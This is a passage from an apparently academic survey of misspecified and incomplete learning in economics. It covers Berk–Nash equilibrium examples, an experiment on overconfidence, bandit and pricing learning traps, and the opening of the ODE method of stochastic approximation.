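An example that goes back to Nyarko (1991) has no equilibrium in which the player always takes the same action. In Esponda and Pouzo's version, a firm charges either 2 or 10 in each period. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so average revenue is 68 or 20, and the firm should always charge 2. The firm believes that sales equal α − β × price plus normal noise with variance 1, and it considers only intercepts α between 33 and 40 and slopes β between 3 and 3.5. The line through the two true averages has α = 42 and β = 4, both outside these ranges.

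With normal noise of known variance, the KL divergence is half the squared error in predicted average sales. If the firm charges 10 in a share s of periods, the best-fitting model minimises

½(1 − s)(34 − (α − 2β))² + ½s(2 − (α − 10β))².

Suppose the firm always charges 2. The only line within its limits that predicts the resulting sales of 34 has α = 40 and β = 3. That line predicts sales of 10 at price 10, and so revenue of 100 instead of 68, so the firm wants to switch. Now suppose it always charges 10. The lines that predict the resulting sales of 2 have α = 2 + 10β, with β between 3.1 and 3.5. They all predict revenue between 53.6 and 60 at price 2, compared with 20 at price 10, so the firm again wants to switch. Neither price alone is an equilibrium, so the firm's price cannot converge.

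An equilibrium must therefore use both prices, and the firm must expect the same revenue from each, so 2(α − 2β) = 10(α − 10β), or α = 12β. When s is small, the best-fitting intercept is 40, the highest the firm allows. Given α = 40, a slope of 3 fits sales at price 2 exactly and a slope of 3.8 fits sales at price 10. The best-fitting slope is an average of the two with weights 4(1 − s) and 100s, because an error in the slope shifts predicted sales in proportion to the price, and the criterion squares that shift. Equal revenue requires β = 10/3, so the slope of 3.8 must have 5/12 of the total weight, which gives s = 1/36.

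There is no other equilibrium, because the firm strictly prefers 10 when s is below 1/36 and 2 when s is above it. The firm never randomises, so 1/36 is a long-run share of periods. Showing whether its behaviour approaches that share requires the tools of a later section.

In equilibrium the firm predicts sales of 33.3 at price 2 and 6.7 at price 10, and it is wrong about both prices it uses. Its forecast of average revenue is still right, because the condition that determines β sets the average of price times forecast error, which is the error in forecast revenue, to zero. The firm expects to earn 66.7 per period and does, so comparing total revenue with the forecast would not reveal its mistake. It could earn 1.3 more per period.

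### An overconfident worker

The monopolist's mistake is restricting the numbers it considers. In other cases, the learner is sure of something false and interprets the data in light of that belief. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) studies a person with unrealistically high expectations whose results also depend on an external factor. Esponda and Pouzo give a special case in which this factor is the return to effort.

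A worker's output is (A + x)θ* plus normal noise, where A is ability, x is effort and θ* is the return. The worker is certain that ability is B, which is greater than A, and learns only about the return. If effort stays at x, average output is (A + x)θ*, and the return that explains it, given the inflated ability, is

θ = θ* × (A + x)/(B + x).

This is always less than θ*. The worker chooses effort so that its marginal cost equals the believed return, and an equilibrium is an effort level at which both conditions hold.

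Suppose A = 1, B = 2, θ* = 1 and effort costs x²/2, so the worker's effort equals the believed return and the right effort is 1. The worker starts with the correct belief, θ = 1. With effort 1, the worker expects an output of 3 but gets 2 on average. The worker doesn't question their ability, so they conclude that the return is lower than expected, and 2/3 fits the data. They cut effort to 2/3, output falls to 5/3, and a return of 5/8 now fits. The next value is 13/21, and the sequence converges to about 0.618. The worker's payoff falls from 1.5 to about 1.43. These steps assume that the worker keeps each effort level until beliefs have adjusted. A Bayesian weighs all past periods together and moves more slowly.

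Lower effort makes the problem worse, because ability then accounts for a larger part of output and overestimating it distorts the inferred return more. Heidhues and colleagues call this kind of learning self-defeating, because more experience takes the worker away from a belief that was right at the start. They also prove that beliefs converge under weak conditions, which the equilibrium argument alone cannot show. At the resting point, the worker expects an output of 2.618 × 0.618 = 1.618, which equals the average output that 0.618 units of effort produce.

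### A laboratory test

Götte and Kozakiewicz (2022), in *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, tested this mechanism on 171 men, mostly students, at the University of Bonn. The men took an IQ test, and a week later the experimenters measured how highly each thought he had ranked. Of the 171, 79 overrated their rank, by about 30 percentiles on average; 79 underrated it, by about 20; and 13 got it right.

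Each man then played six rounds. In each round he had four guesses at a hidden whole number between −10 and 10, and he earned more the closer he came. After a guess he saw a payoff which, apart from constants and a little noise, was

28.6 × rank + number − 0.48 × |guess − number|,

with rank measured from 0 to 1. A disappointing payoff could mean a low rank or a low number. The participants had tables of all the combinations consistent with each payoff, so poor arithmetic could not explain much of their error.

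Suppose a man overrates himself by ten percentiles, which is worth 2.86 on this scale, and the true number is 0. The experimenters had told everyone to guess 0 first. His payoff is 2.86 less than he expected, and if he never doubts his rank, he infers that the number is about −1.9. Guessing −1.9 takes him further from the truth and lowers his payoff again, so his next inferences are −3.2 and −4.0, which converge to −2.86/(1 − 0.48) = −5.5. A man who underrates himself by the same amount first jumps to 5.5. That guess lowers his payoff so much that he corrects to 2.86/(1 + 0.48) = 1.9, where he stays. The theory therefore predicts that feedback magnifies the effects of overconfidence and dampens those of underconfidence.

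In half of the rounds, the experimenters broke the loop by calculating the feedback on the second and third guesses from the first guess, and they told the participants so. New guesses then produced no new data. The table shows the overconfident men's average distance from the hidden number.

| Guess | Feedback depends on the latest guess | Feedback depends on the first guess only |
|---|---|---|
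| Second | −3.69 | −3.07 |
| Third | −4.25 | −2.68 |
| Fourth | −4.52 | −2.71 |

The men drifted away from the truth only when their guesses produced the data. The same men played both kinds of round, so a difference in intelligence between overconfident and other participants cannot explain the gap. The third guess was significantly lower than the second (p = 0.019), but the fourth was not significantly different from the third. The underconfident men overshot and then corrected, as predicted.

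The overconfident men's errors were about 40% smaller than the model predicts. The model assumes that people never revise their view of their own ability, but these men's average overestimate fell from 29.4 percentiles to 16.5 over the session, and 18% of them ended with an accurate view. When Götte and Kozakiewicz inferred each man's current view of his ability from his second guess, the model explained 73.5% of the variation in the third and fourth guesses, up from 52.3%.

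Four guesses are few for testing a claim about steady states, although the experimenters calculated that the model's average fourth guess for overconfident men (−7.80) was already close to its limit (−8.42). The experiment is best read as evidence for the feedback mechanism and the direction in which it pushes people.

A year later, 155 other men played the same game with payoffs that depended on a stranger's test result. Men who overrated the stranger ended up about 1.1 closer to the hidden number than men who overrated themselves. They were also more willing to lower their opinion of the stranger than the other men were to lower their opinion of themselves. Assuming that people are certain of a false belief is therefore more accurate when the belief flatters them.

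*The Evolution and Economic Consequences of Overconfidence* (Drobner, 2025) summarises an online experiment, run with Yeşim Orhun, that is closer to the worker's problem than the Bonn experiment, where participants chose numbers rather than effort. In a simulated labour market, 2,011 people in the United States earned money that depended either on chance or on relative performance, drew conclusions about how well effort paid, and then chose how hard to work. Overconfidence about ability distorted their conclusions and, as a result, their later effort.

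### Nash and self-confirming equilibrium

Berk–Nash equilibrium places weaker requirements on beliefs than the two standard notions of a steady state that preceded it. In a Nash equilibrium, beliefs are right about everything, including what would follow from actions that nobody takes. In a self-confirming equilibrium, which Drew Fudenberg and David Levine defined in 1993, beliefs are right about the consequences of the actions people take but may be wrong about the rest. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, beliefs only have to be the best that the learner's set of models allows, so they can be wrong even about the consequences of actions the learner takes every day.

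If the learner's set of models contains the true one, the smallest divergence is zero, so every best-fitting model predicts the true distribution of outcomes for the chosen actions. Berk–Nash and self-confirming equilibrium are then the same. If the data also rule out every model that is wrong about an action the learner didn't choose, the learner's choice is objectively optimal.

The monopolist's equilibrium is not self-confirming, because the monopolist's sales forecasts are wrong at both prices. The overconfident worker, however, forecasts output correctly at the chosen effort and is wrong only about other effort levels. The misspecification still matters, because it prevents the worker from reaching the correct belief. A worker who allowed for every level of ability could settle at the right effort of 1, but the overconfident worker's only steady state is an effort of 0.618.

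The buyer who ignores the link between price and quality is in the same position. Suppose sellers' values are uniform between 0 and 1, and each item is worth 0.5 more to the buyer than to its seller. An offer of p attracts the sellers with values below p, so the items that change hands are worth p/2 + 0.5 to the buyer on average. The buyer learns this average correctly but thinks it would be the same at any price, and therefore offers half of it. The steady-state offer is 1/3, below the most profitable offer of 1/2, and the buyer never sees that a higher offer would attract better items.

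### Ties between best-fitting models

Berk–Nash equilibrium requires that the chosen actions be optimal under some belief over the best-fitting models. When several models tie for best fit, this requirement can be too strict or too loose, and theorists have proposed both looser and stricter versions.

Berk–Nash equilibrium is too strict when the shares of actions converge but the learner's beliefs do not. Suppose the self-correcting learner who considers only θ = 1/4 and θ = 3/4 also has a third action x3, which always pays 0.6 and produces a 1 half the time. The learner still thinks that actions do not affect outcomes. When it has seen equally many ones and zeros, it finds the two models equally likely, expects to win half the time with x1 or x2, and takes x3. If ones lead by one observation, the odds for 3/4 are three to one, so the learner expects x2 to win with probability 0.625 and takes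 it. If zeros lead, it takes x1. The counts keep evening out, and in the long run the learner spends a third of its time on each action.

No single belief makes all three actions optimal. A belief that made x1 and x2 equally good would give each a one-half chance of winning, and x3 would then be better than either. So these long-run shares are not a Berk–Nash equilibrium, although learning leads to them with probability one. Weak identification fails here because the two models fit equally well but disagree about the outcomes of every action. A generalized Berk–Nash equilibrium allows each action in use to be optimal under a different belief over the best-fitting models. Esponda and Pouzo show that whenever the action frequency converges, the limit is a generalized Berk–Nash equilibrium, with or without weak identification.

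The definition is too loose when it justifies an action by a belief that the learner cannot sustain. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, describe a firm that can charge 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7. Its customers' valuations are uniform between 3 and 7, but the firm considers only two possibilities, uniform between 0 and 8 or uniform between 2 and 10. At a price of 5, half of the customers buy, while the two hypotheses predict 3/8 and 5/8, so they fit the data equally well. The best price is 5 under the higher range and 4 under the lower. Price 5 is therefore the only single price that is an equilibrium, and it is supported by a belief in the higher range.

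The firm's price still does not converge to 5. At that price, each sale multiplies the odds of the higher range by 5/3 and each refusal divides them by 5/3. The log odds follow a random walk without drift, like those of the two tied coins. Eventually the firm comes to favour the lower range and cuts its price to 4. At 4, three quarters of the customers buy, as the higher range predicts, so the firm soon favours the higher range again and returns to 5. It therefore gives up price 5 infinitely often. If the firm cares only about current revenue, the share of periods at price 5 nevertheless tends to one, because a driftless walk stays away from zero for very long stretches, while the visits to price 4 are short on average.

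A uniform Berk–Nash equilibrium rules out such cases. It requires that if several outcome distributions fit an action's data equally well, then for each of them, some belief over the models that predict that distribution makes the action optimal. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that a learner, however patient, can settle only on actions that meet this requirement, as long as the prior does not thin out too quickly near any best-fitting model. Their proof relies on the fact that, while the learner repeats an action, the observed shares of outcomes stray from the true shares by an amount of order 1/√t, infinitely often and in every direction. Each of the tied distributions therefore fits the observed data best again and again, and the action has to remain optimal under all of them. The requirement adds nothing to Berk–Nash equilibrium when only one distribution fits best. As the firm's problem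 shows, a uniform equilibrium need not exist, and then the learner never settles on an action.

Uniformity still allows an action that only ties for best, and a learner may drop such an action after the slightest change in beliefs. An action is a uniformly strict Berk–Nash equilibrium if it is the only optimal action under every belief on its best-fitting models. As a later section explains, learning converges to an action with high probability from all beliefs close enough to its best-fitting models exactly when the action is uniformly strict. Price 5 is not uniformly strict because it is the only optimal price under just one of the two tied hypotheses.

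A uniformly strict action can earn less than an alternative. In another example from the same paper, a seller produces x = 1 or x = 2 and earns x(4.5 − x − y), where y is a competitor's output, also 1 or 2. The competitor sees the seller's choice first, then produces 2 with probability 2/3 after a low output and 1/3 after a high one. The seller wrongly thinks the competitor chooses without seeing its output. After a long run of low output, the seller earns 1.83 per period on average and thinks high output would earn 1.67, because it expects the competitor to keep producing 5/3 on average. High output would in fact earn 2.33. Both outputs are uniformly strict equilibria, and either can become permanent from any starting belief that does not rule out any possible value of the competitor's probabilities.

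### Singular equilibrium

Uniformity deals with ties between models that predict different outcomes for the chosen action, but models can also tie when they agree about that action and disagree about the others. Data from the chosen action never separate these models, and the definitions above let the learner believe whichever one justifies its behaviour. In October 2026 Jin proposed a refinement for this case, based on Jin's theorem that the posterior favours the tied models with the smallest local learning coefficient. The refinement, called singular equilibrium, is an action that is optimal under some belief that puts all its weight on those favoured models.

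Jin's worker with the stalled career can now choose between staying in the current job and taking a new one, which costs an extra 0.1 per period. With ability q, the worker expects q(q − 0.8) from staying and q(q − 0.5) − 0.1 from the new job, since circumstances c cancel out of the total. In truth, both jobs produce zero on average before the cost. If the worker always takes the new job, the results are perfectly explained by either no ability (q = 0) or q = c = 0.5. Under the second explanation, the new job is worth −0.1 and the old one −0.15, so taking the new job is a Berk–Nash equilibrium. But the posterior concentrates on the first explanation, under which the old job is worth 0 and the new one −0.1. The worker therefore returns to the old job, and staying there is the only singular equilibrium.

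Jin proves that every action a learner settles on is a singular equilibrium if the prior is smooth and identification is weak. The strict version of singular equilibrium also covers stable actions that the older theory missed, such as staying. Staying is not a uniformly strict Berk–Nash equilibrium, because one of the perfectly fitting explanations (q = c = 0.8) makes the new job look better. It is still stable, because learning does not favour that explanation. This selection is slow, though. After 10,000 periods, the odds in favour of the "no ability" explanation have grown only about 100-fold, and a strong enough prior can outweigh that for a long time.

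A singular equilibrium may not exist, and then the learner's action never settles, even if the set of models contains the truth. Suppose we change Jin's example so that ability is a handicap in the new job. The worker expects q(q − 0.5) from staying and 2(0.5 − q) + (c − 0.5) − 0.2 from moving, and the truth is q = c = 0.5. Staying is then truly worth 0 and moving −0.2, so the worker should stay. But the results of staying fit "no ability" (q = 0) as well as they fit the truth, and the posterior drifts towards "no ability", under which the new job is worth at least 0.3. The worker moves, results there shift the posterior back towards the truth, and the worker returns to the old job, where the drift starts again. Each period in the new job cuts the odds of "no ability" by a constant factor on average, while staying raises them only like the square root of the time spent, so the stays should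 become roughly exponentially longer as the cycle repeats.

In 1988 David Easley and Nicholas Kiefer proved that the beliefs of a correctly specified Bayesian who chooses actions converge for almost every true parameter. As in Doob's theorem, the exceptions have probability zero under the learner's own prior. Jin's cycle is consistent with this result because it occurs only at q = c = 0.5, a point with prior probability zero.

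## When the learner stops producing informative data

Easley and Kiefer's theorem guarantees that a correctly specified learner's beliefs almost always converge, but not that they converge to the truth. Beliefs can also stop changing because the learner's own actions no longer produce data about what it is unsure of. Economists call this incomplete learning, and it can happen even when the learner's model is correctly specified and it applies Bayes' rule correctly.

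Suppose a machine pays 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, while a safe alternative always pays 0.5. The learner knows what the alternative pays and starts with a uniform prior over the machine's probability of paying. It plays the machine as long as it expects at least 0.5 from it, which it does while it has had at least as many wins as losses. Each play raises the lead of wins over losses by 1 with probability 0.7 and lowers it by 1 with probability 0.3, so the lead reaches −1 at some point with probability 0.3/0.7, or about 43%. The learner then switches to the alternative and never switches back, because it no longer gets the data from the machine that would correct its estimate.

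Statisticians call this a bandit problem: the learner chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs and sees only the payoff of the option it chose. A learner who cares about the future has a reason to give the machine more chances. If it quit only when losses exceeded wins by five, it would abandon the machine in (3/7)⁵, or 1.4%, of runs. But *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) showed that even a learner who takes full account of the value of information can still have a positive probability of settling on the worse option if it discounts the future at a fixed rate. Discounting limits how much information can be worth, so after enough losses another try is no longer worthwhile.

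### Prices that carry no information

Rothschild's seller had finitely many prices to choose from, so each experiment had a fixed cost. McLennan (1984), in *Price dispersion and incomplete learning in the long run*, showed that a seller may stop learning even if it can set any price and so experiment as cautiously as it likes. The seller in the model faces one of two demand curves that cross.

Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, give an example with two possible demand curves. At price p a customer buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9p under hypothesis 0 and 0.8 − 0.3p under hypothesis 1. The revenue-maximising prices are 0.78 and 1.33 respectively. At a price of 1 both hypotheses predict a sale half the time, so neither a sale nor a refusal changes the odds between them. A seller who maximises expected revenue from the next customer charges exactly 1 when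 they assign hypothesis 1 a probability of 2/3.

If the belief exceeds 2/3 by a small amount η, the seller charges about 0.6η more than 1, and at that price the two sale probabilities differ by 0.36η. By Bayes' rule, a sale raises the excess to 1.16η and a refusal lowers it to 0.84η. Sales and refusals are about equally likely, and one sale plus one refusal leaves 1.16 × 0.84 = 0.974 of the original excess. After 1,000 customers the typical excess is a few millionths of what it was. Loertscher and McLennan (2020), in *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, call this a "stochastic ratchet effect" because, near the critical belief, the steps get smaller as the belief moves closer to it.

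The belief never crosses 2/3 because its steps shrink as it gets close. Suppose the seller starts at 1/2 and hypothesis 1 is true. The belief cannot converge to 0, since a correctly specified Bayesian does not become certain of a falsehood, so it converges to 2/3 and the price to 1 with probability one. If hypothesis 0 is true, the belief converges to 0 in half of all runs and to 2/3 in the other half. This split follows because the belief is a martingale under the seller's prior, so its limit must average 1/2. Since the limit is either 0 or 2/3, it is 2/3 with prior probability 3/4. A seller stuck at 2/3 loses 6% of the best possible revenue if hypothesis 1 is true and 8% if hypothesis 0 is.

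This seller ignores the value of information. Loertscher and McLennan prove that such learning traps can survive even when the learner takes that value into account, if the learner discounts the future heavily enough. With light discounting, a price close to 1 is generally a poor choice, and the optimal price jumps from one side of 1 to the other. Easley and Kiefer, who allowed much more general sets of actions, likewise found some problems in which a learner following the best policy learns everything and others in which it does not.

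### Learning an intercept and a slope

In the seller's problem, only one price is uninformative, but in the model of Kaji and colleagues, every action is uninformative in a similar way if the learner repeats it. Outcomes are y = α + βx + ε, where the noise ε is normal with variance 1. The learner starts with a normal prior over α and β and chooses x based on its posterior. Repeating an action x reveals the mean outcome at x, but every pair (a, b) with a + bx = α + βx fits that mean equally well, so the learner has to vary its action to learn the slope β.

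Let V_t be the slope precision, the inverse of the posterior variance of β. Bayes' rule gives

V_{t+1} = V_t + [A_t/(A_t + 1)] × (x_{t+1} − x̄_t)²

where x̄_t is the average past action and A_t is the number of past observations, both counting the prior as if it were earlier data. The factor A_t/(A_t + 1) soon approaches 1, so each period adds roughly the squared gap between today's action and the average past action. If the gaps shrink like 1/t, their squares have a finite sum, and the learner gathers a finite amount of information about the slope in infinitely many periods. If they shrink like 1/√t, the sum grows like log t, slowly but without limit.

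The slope error has variance 1/V_t, so V_t takes the place of the sample size in learning the slope. Kaji and colleagues prove that, with prior probability one, either V_t grows without limit and the posterior concentrates on the truth, or V_t stays bounded and the slope estimate converges to a wrong number. In the second case, the action settles at a single value, and the learner correctly predicts the mean outcome at that value.

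Suppose α = 1 and β = 2, and the learner is a firm that earns y − x²/2 per period and maximises the current period's expected payoff. It then chooses x = b, its current estimate of the slope. With that action, it expects an outcome of a + b², while the actual average is 1 + 2b. The average outcome therefore matches the firm's prediction for every belief with a = 1 + 2b − b². Each of these is a Berk–Nash equilibrium belief, even though the firm's model is correctly specified.

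| Believed slope b, and action | Believed intercept a | Mean outcome, predicted and observed | Payoff per period | Predicted mean outcome at x = 2 (truth: 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 2 | 1.875 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | −2 | 7 | 2.5 | 4 |

A firm that believes a = 2 and b = 1 chooses x = 1, where it predicts an outcome of 3 and sees 3 on average. It earns 2.5 and thinks x = 2 would earn 2, but x = 2 would actually earn 3. A few dozen periods at x = 2 would reveal the error, since outcomes there average 5 and the firm expects 4.

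### Why responsive actions settle down

The firm changes its action whenever its estimate changes, and one might expect these changes to supply the missing variation. To see why they do not, let D_t be the gap x_{t+1} − x̄_t. Near the truth and after many periods, an outcome with noise ε_{t+1} moves the slope estimate by about D_t × ε_{t+1}/V_t. The next action moves by the same amount, and the average action hardly moves, so

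D_{t+1} ≈ (1 + ε_{t+1}/V_t) × D_t

The multiplier averages 1, but its logarithm averages less than 0, so the gap tends to shrink, as the seller's excess belief did. When V_t = 4, a shock of one standard deviation multiplies the gap by 1.25 or 0.75, and one shock in each direction leaves about 94% of it. If the estimate moves towards the average action, the action follows it. Later outcomes then carry less information about the slope, so they do little to move the estimate away again. A learner that switched between two fixed actions would avoid this, because each switch would add a fixed amount of precision.

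The shrinkage weakens as precision accumulates, because the average logarithm is roughly −1/(2V²). Kaji and colleagues prove that V_t does not grow enough to nearly stop the shrinkage, though this would be possible in principle if the gaps shrank slowly enough. A continuous-time approximation gives some intuition. A learner with slope precision 4 expects the total future change in its estimate to have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, because its remaining uncertainty is no larger than that. If its action is only 0.1 from the average, the estimate has about an 84% probability of returning to the average action and getting stuck there, even if the average never moves. In reality the average moves towards the current action, which narrows the gap further.

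Their general condition is called transversality. Let h(a, b) be the action that the learner's rule prescribes when it is certain of a and b, and let h_a and h_b be its partial derivatives. Transversality requires

h_b ≠ h × h_a

Suppose the learner raises b by a small amount and lowers a by h times that amount, so that its prediction for the current action stays the same. Transversality means that this revision changes the action, even though data from the current action cannot confirm or refute the revision. For x = b, h_a is 0 and h_b is 1, so the condition always holds.

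The theorem covers true parameters where transversality holds and the rule is smooth near certainty, and those where the rule stays at an endpoint of the allowed range. For any normal prior that leaves both α and β uncertain, complete learning has probability zero on this set, and for almost every parameter in it the slope estimate converges to a wrong value with probability one. For the firm in the example, the set contains almost every parameter, so the firm can work out at the start that it will never learn the slope. This does not contradict Doob's theorem, which assumes independent data.

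The firm's posterior variance has a positive limit, so the firm need not become sure of a false slope. If the truth is a draw from its prior, its squared error matches that variance on average. The failure is more serious when the prior is concentrated in the wrong place. Kaji and colleagues prove that near any wrong belief on the no-surprise curve, there are priors from which beliefs stay close by with probability arbitrarily close to one. Unlike the overconfident worker, this learner can revise its belief about the intercept, but it does not produce the data that would make it do so.

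In one simulation, 2,000 advertisers used the rule x = b for 5,000 periods, with α and β both 10. All had the same prior, centred on the truth, and differed only in their luck with sales. By the end, 56% overestimated the intercept and 44% underestimated it, and their estimates had almost stopped changing.

### Steering towards a target

A central bank might instead choose the action it expects to bring the outcome to a target y*. It solves a + bx = y*, so its action is h = (y* − a)/b. A small increase in a changes this action at a rate of −1/b, and a small increase in b changes it at exactly h times that rate, so transversality fails everywhere. If the bank revises a and b but still predicts y* for its current action, it has no reason to change that action.

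This rule can learn the truth. Kaji and colleagues consider a target of 0, actions between −1 and 1, and independent priors for α and β centred on 0 and 1 with variance s. They prove that if s is below 1/32, the probability of complete learning is at least 1 − 32s, which is 96.8% when s = 0.001. The bank moves its action to offset errors in its estimate of the mean outcome. Those errors come from average noise and shrink only like 1/√t, so the sum of the squared gaps is infinite.

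In practice this learning is extremely slow. In a rough calculation near the truth, the slope precision grows like (log t)/β². With s = 0.001 the precision starts at 1,000, and a million periods add fewer than 10 to it. No real bank would get near the limit that "complete learning" describes. Some target-steering rules don't reach it even in theory. Lai and Robbins showed in 1982 that a controller who re-estimates by least squares after each period can converge to the wrong end of its allowed range.

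### How much variation least squares needs

Also in 1982, Tze Leung Lai and Ching Zong Wei gave a condition under which least squares finds the true coefficients when earlier outcomes influence the choice of x. The noise terms must be martingale differences with slightly more than a finite variance. The smallest eigenvalue of the matrix XᵀX, where X lists the regressors period by period, must go to infinity faster than the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue. For an intercept and one slope, with bounded actions, this means that V_t/log t must go to infinity. Under the bank's rule the ratio tends to a constant, so the rule just misses the condition.

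Unlimited variation in x does not by itself ensure that least squares finds the true slope β. Suppose someone who can see the past shocks chooses x_{t+1} = x̄_t + c × ε̄_t, where ε̄_t is the average shock so far and c is positive. The squared gap between x_{t+1} and x̄_t is about c²/t on average, so V_t grows like c² log t. Yet the least-squares slope converges to β − 1/c. When past shocks have been high, the next action is high too, but its own shock averages zero. The new outcome therefore tends to be lower than the earlier ones at lower x would suggest, and the estimated slope comes out too low.

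Kaji and colleagues note that a 1981 example of this kind, by Lai and Robbins, depends on choosing actions by looking at past shocks. The learner in Kaji and colleagues' paper sees only actions and outcomes, which reveal the shocks only to someone who already knows α and β. A rule could use particular values for α and β to compute the shocks, and it would fail in the same way if those values were correct. But those values have prior probability zero. The Bayesian result needs only V_t → ∞ because it allows exceptions of prior probability zero, whereas Lai and Wei's condition works for every true parameter.

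### Biased averages in the records

Learners who stop early also leave misleading records. When the machine pays 70% of the time, 57% of learners play forever and record a success rate of 0.7. The other 43% quit with a rate below one half. An analyst who averaged the final rates of all learners would get about 0.45 and rank the machine below the alternative that pays 0.5.

The martingale property still holds and explains the bias. By any fixed date, let N be a learner's number of plays and M its share of wins. Each play adds a surplus over 0.7 that has expected value zero, so N × (M − 0.7) also has expected value zero. Rearranging gives

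E[M] − 0.7 = −Cov(N, M)/E[N]

Learners who have done well play more, so the covariance between a learner's number of plays and win rate is positive, and the average of the learners' win rates is too low. Dividing all learners' wins by all their plays removes this bias because it gives each play the same weight.

Xinkun Nie and colleagues proved in 2018 that this downward bias arises under a broad class of rules that favour options with good past results. In 2019 Jaehyeok Shin, Aaditya Ramdas and Alessandro Rinaldo showed that the direction of the bias depends on how the data are collected. Sampling an option more after good results biases its average downwards, but stopping the experiment after good results, or reporting only the option that came out best, biases it upwards. For instance, someone who tosses a fair coin once and tosses again only after tails records a share of heads of 0.625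 on average. Vitor Hadad and colleagues (2021) constructed valid confidence intervals by reweighting observations according to how likely the experiment was to choose each option. Their method requires an experiment that randomises and never rules an option out, a requirement the learners above do not meet.

### Patient learners

The firm with x = b ignores the future, but Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026) show in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* that a forward-looking firm would not experiment enough to learn the slope either. Their learner follows the optimal policy given a discount factor δ, the weight it puts on a payoff one period later. For every δ below 1, the slope estimate still converges to a wrong value with probability one at almost every regular parameter. A parameter is regular if the best action is unique and meets some mild conditions. In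 the advertising, pricing and inflation examples they study, almost all parameters are regular.

A rough calculation shows why the firm eventually stops experimenting. Suppose its best action for the current period equals its average past action. Moving a distance d away costs d²/2 today and adds about d² to the slope precision V. Uncertainty about the slope costs the firm 1/(2V) per period on average, so the extra precision is worth about d²/(2V²) in each later period. With discount factor δ, these gains total δ/(1 − δ) times that amount, so experimenting pays only while V² < δ/(1 − δ), whatever the size of d. The firm stops experimenting when V reaches about 10 if δ = 0.99, and about 100 if δ = 0.9999. After that, the gaps shrink as they do for a firm that ignores the future.

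The actual proof is harder because an optimal policy need not be smooth, and the learner may be indifferent between several actions. The companion paper handles this by showing that, near certainty, every optimal action lies very close to a smooth rule that satisfies transversality. The distance is at most proportional to the square of the gap plus the remaining uncertainty about the mean outcome, which is too small to stop the gaps from shrinking.

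In the paper's simulations with α and β both 1, firms that began fairly confident in a slope estimate of 0.5 had a median estimate of 0.53 after 1,000 periods, and those that began at 1.5 had a median estimate of 1.36. The simulations use a discount factor of only 0.6, so they provide little evidence about very patient firms.

A firm can lose little money even if it never learns the slope. In the rough calculation, a firm with δ = 0.99 that stops at V = 10 loses about 0.05 per period on average under its own beliefs, compared with a best payoff of 3, and the loss falls as δ rises. Fudenberg and He (2026), in *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments*, prove a general result of this type for problems with finitely many actions and outcomes. As the learner becomes more patient, the payoff it loses through ignorance goes to zero uniformly over all possible truths.

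Their result requires a prior that spreads its probability fairly evenly, which roughly means that its density stays within constant factors of a standard reference prior. They also construct a bandit problem whose prior puts positive probability on a single parameter value, and in which every optimal policy chooses an inferior option forever for some true parameter value. A learner with a well-spread prior can therefore expect patience to protect its payoff, but not to guarantee accurate beliefs. A learner that starts out confident and wrong may end up with both a poor payoff and wrong beliefs, even if it is patient.

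In the model of Kaji and colleagues, complete learning is compatible with optimal behaviour only in the limit of infinite patience. An infinitely patient learner judges a policy by its long-run average payoff. By that standard, a policy is optimal exactly when its total loss, compared with someone who knows the truth, grows more slowly than the number of periods. Research on bandit algorithms often uses the same standard, so an algorithm can meet it even if no learner with a discount factor below 1 would choose it.

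### Experimenting on purpose

A learner can keep producing informative data by sometimes choosing options that don't look best. *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2017) attributes the standard remedy for bandit problems to Herbert Robbins, who proposed in 1952 that the learner depart from the apparently best option on a schedule fixed in advance. Later methods adapt the amount of experimenting to the data, for example by choosing the option whose payoff could plausibly be highest.

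The firm could apply the same idea by alternately adding t^(−1/4) to its preferred action and subtracting it. The squared deviation in period t is 1/√t, so after t periods the deviations have added about 2√t to the slope precision, easily enough to satisfy Lai and Wei's condition. The firm loses √t in total from the deviations and about another √t/2 from the remaining error in the slope. Over 10,000 periods this comes to about 150, whereas a firm stuck at a = 2 and b = 1 loses 5,000.

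Experimenting costs less when the learner has only two hypotheses to tell apart. Harrison and colleagues prove that a seller learns the true demand curve exponentially fast if it keeps its prices at least some minimum distance from uninformative ones. Two modified versions of the short-sighted pricing policy lose only a bounded amount of revenue in total, however many customers arrive. The seller can stop experimenting once it knows the curve, because its best price is also informative. The firm estimating a slope learns nothing more about it by repeating its best action, so it has to keep giving up revenue to vary its actions.

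Keskin and Zeevi ask whether learning can succeed without deliberate experiments. Their learner estimates θ in y = θx + ε by least squares, then acts as if the estimate θ̂ were exact. In one example it chooses x = θ̂ − 1, so when θ̂ = 1, x = 0 and y is pure noise. The true θ was 2.5, yet θ̂ settled near 1 and stayed there in 20% of 2,000 simulated runs. The proportion was still 20% when θ rose and fell within a bounded range, so a changing θ does not automatically help. The learner escapes if θ drifts away from 1 fast enough.

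Keskin and Zeevi also propose a remedy without forced experiments, which estimates θ from a window of recent data and adapts the window's length. With full memory, early observations hold the estimate in place while the actions approach 0. With a short memory, a run of actions near 0 leaves almost no information in the window, so the estimate becomes erratic and pushes the action away from 0 again. They prove that this avoids incomplete learning in a fairly general class of stable and changing environments.

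## The ordinary differential equation method

The equilibrium definitions identify where a learner could settle, but not where a particular learner ends up or whether it settles at all. A short random-walk calculation was enough for the self-reinforcing learner, because only the lead of ones over zeros mattered. A more general tool is stochastic approximation, the study of noisy recursions whose steps shrink over time. Its central result is that such a recursion eventually moves almost exactly like the solution of an ordinary differential equation, which has no randomness and is usually much easier to study.

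### A recursion with shrinking steps

Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, considered an experimenter who can run a noisy experiment at any level x and wants the level at which the average response equals a target α. The average response M(x) moves in one direction as x increases, but the experimenter does not know the function M. Suppose a manufacturer wants to know the height from which half of its glasses break when dropped. It drops a glass from height x_n, records Y_n = 1 if the glass breaks and 0 if it survives, and drops the next one from

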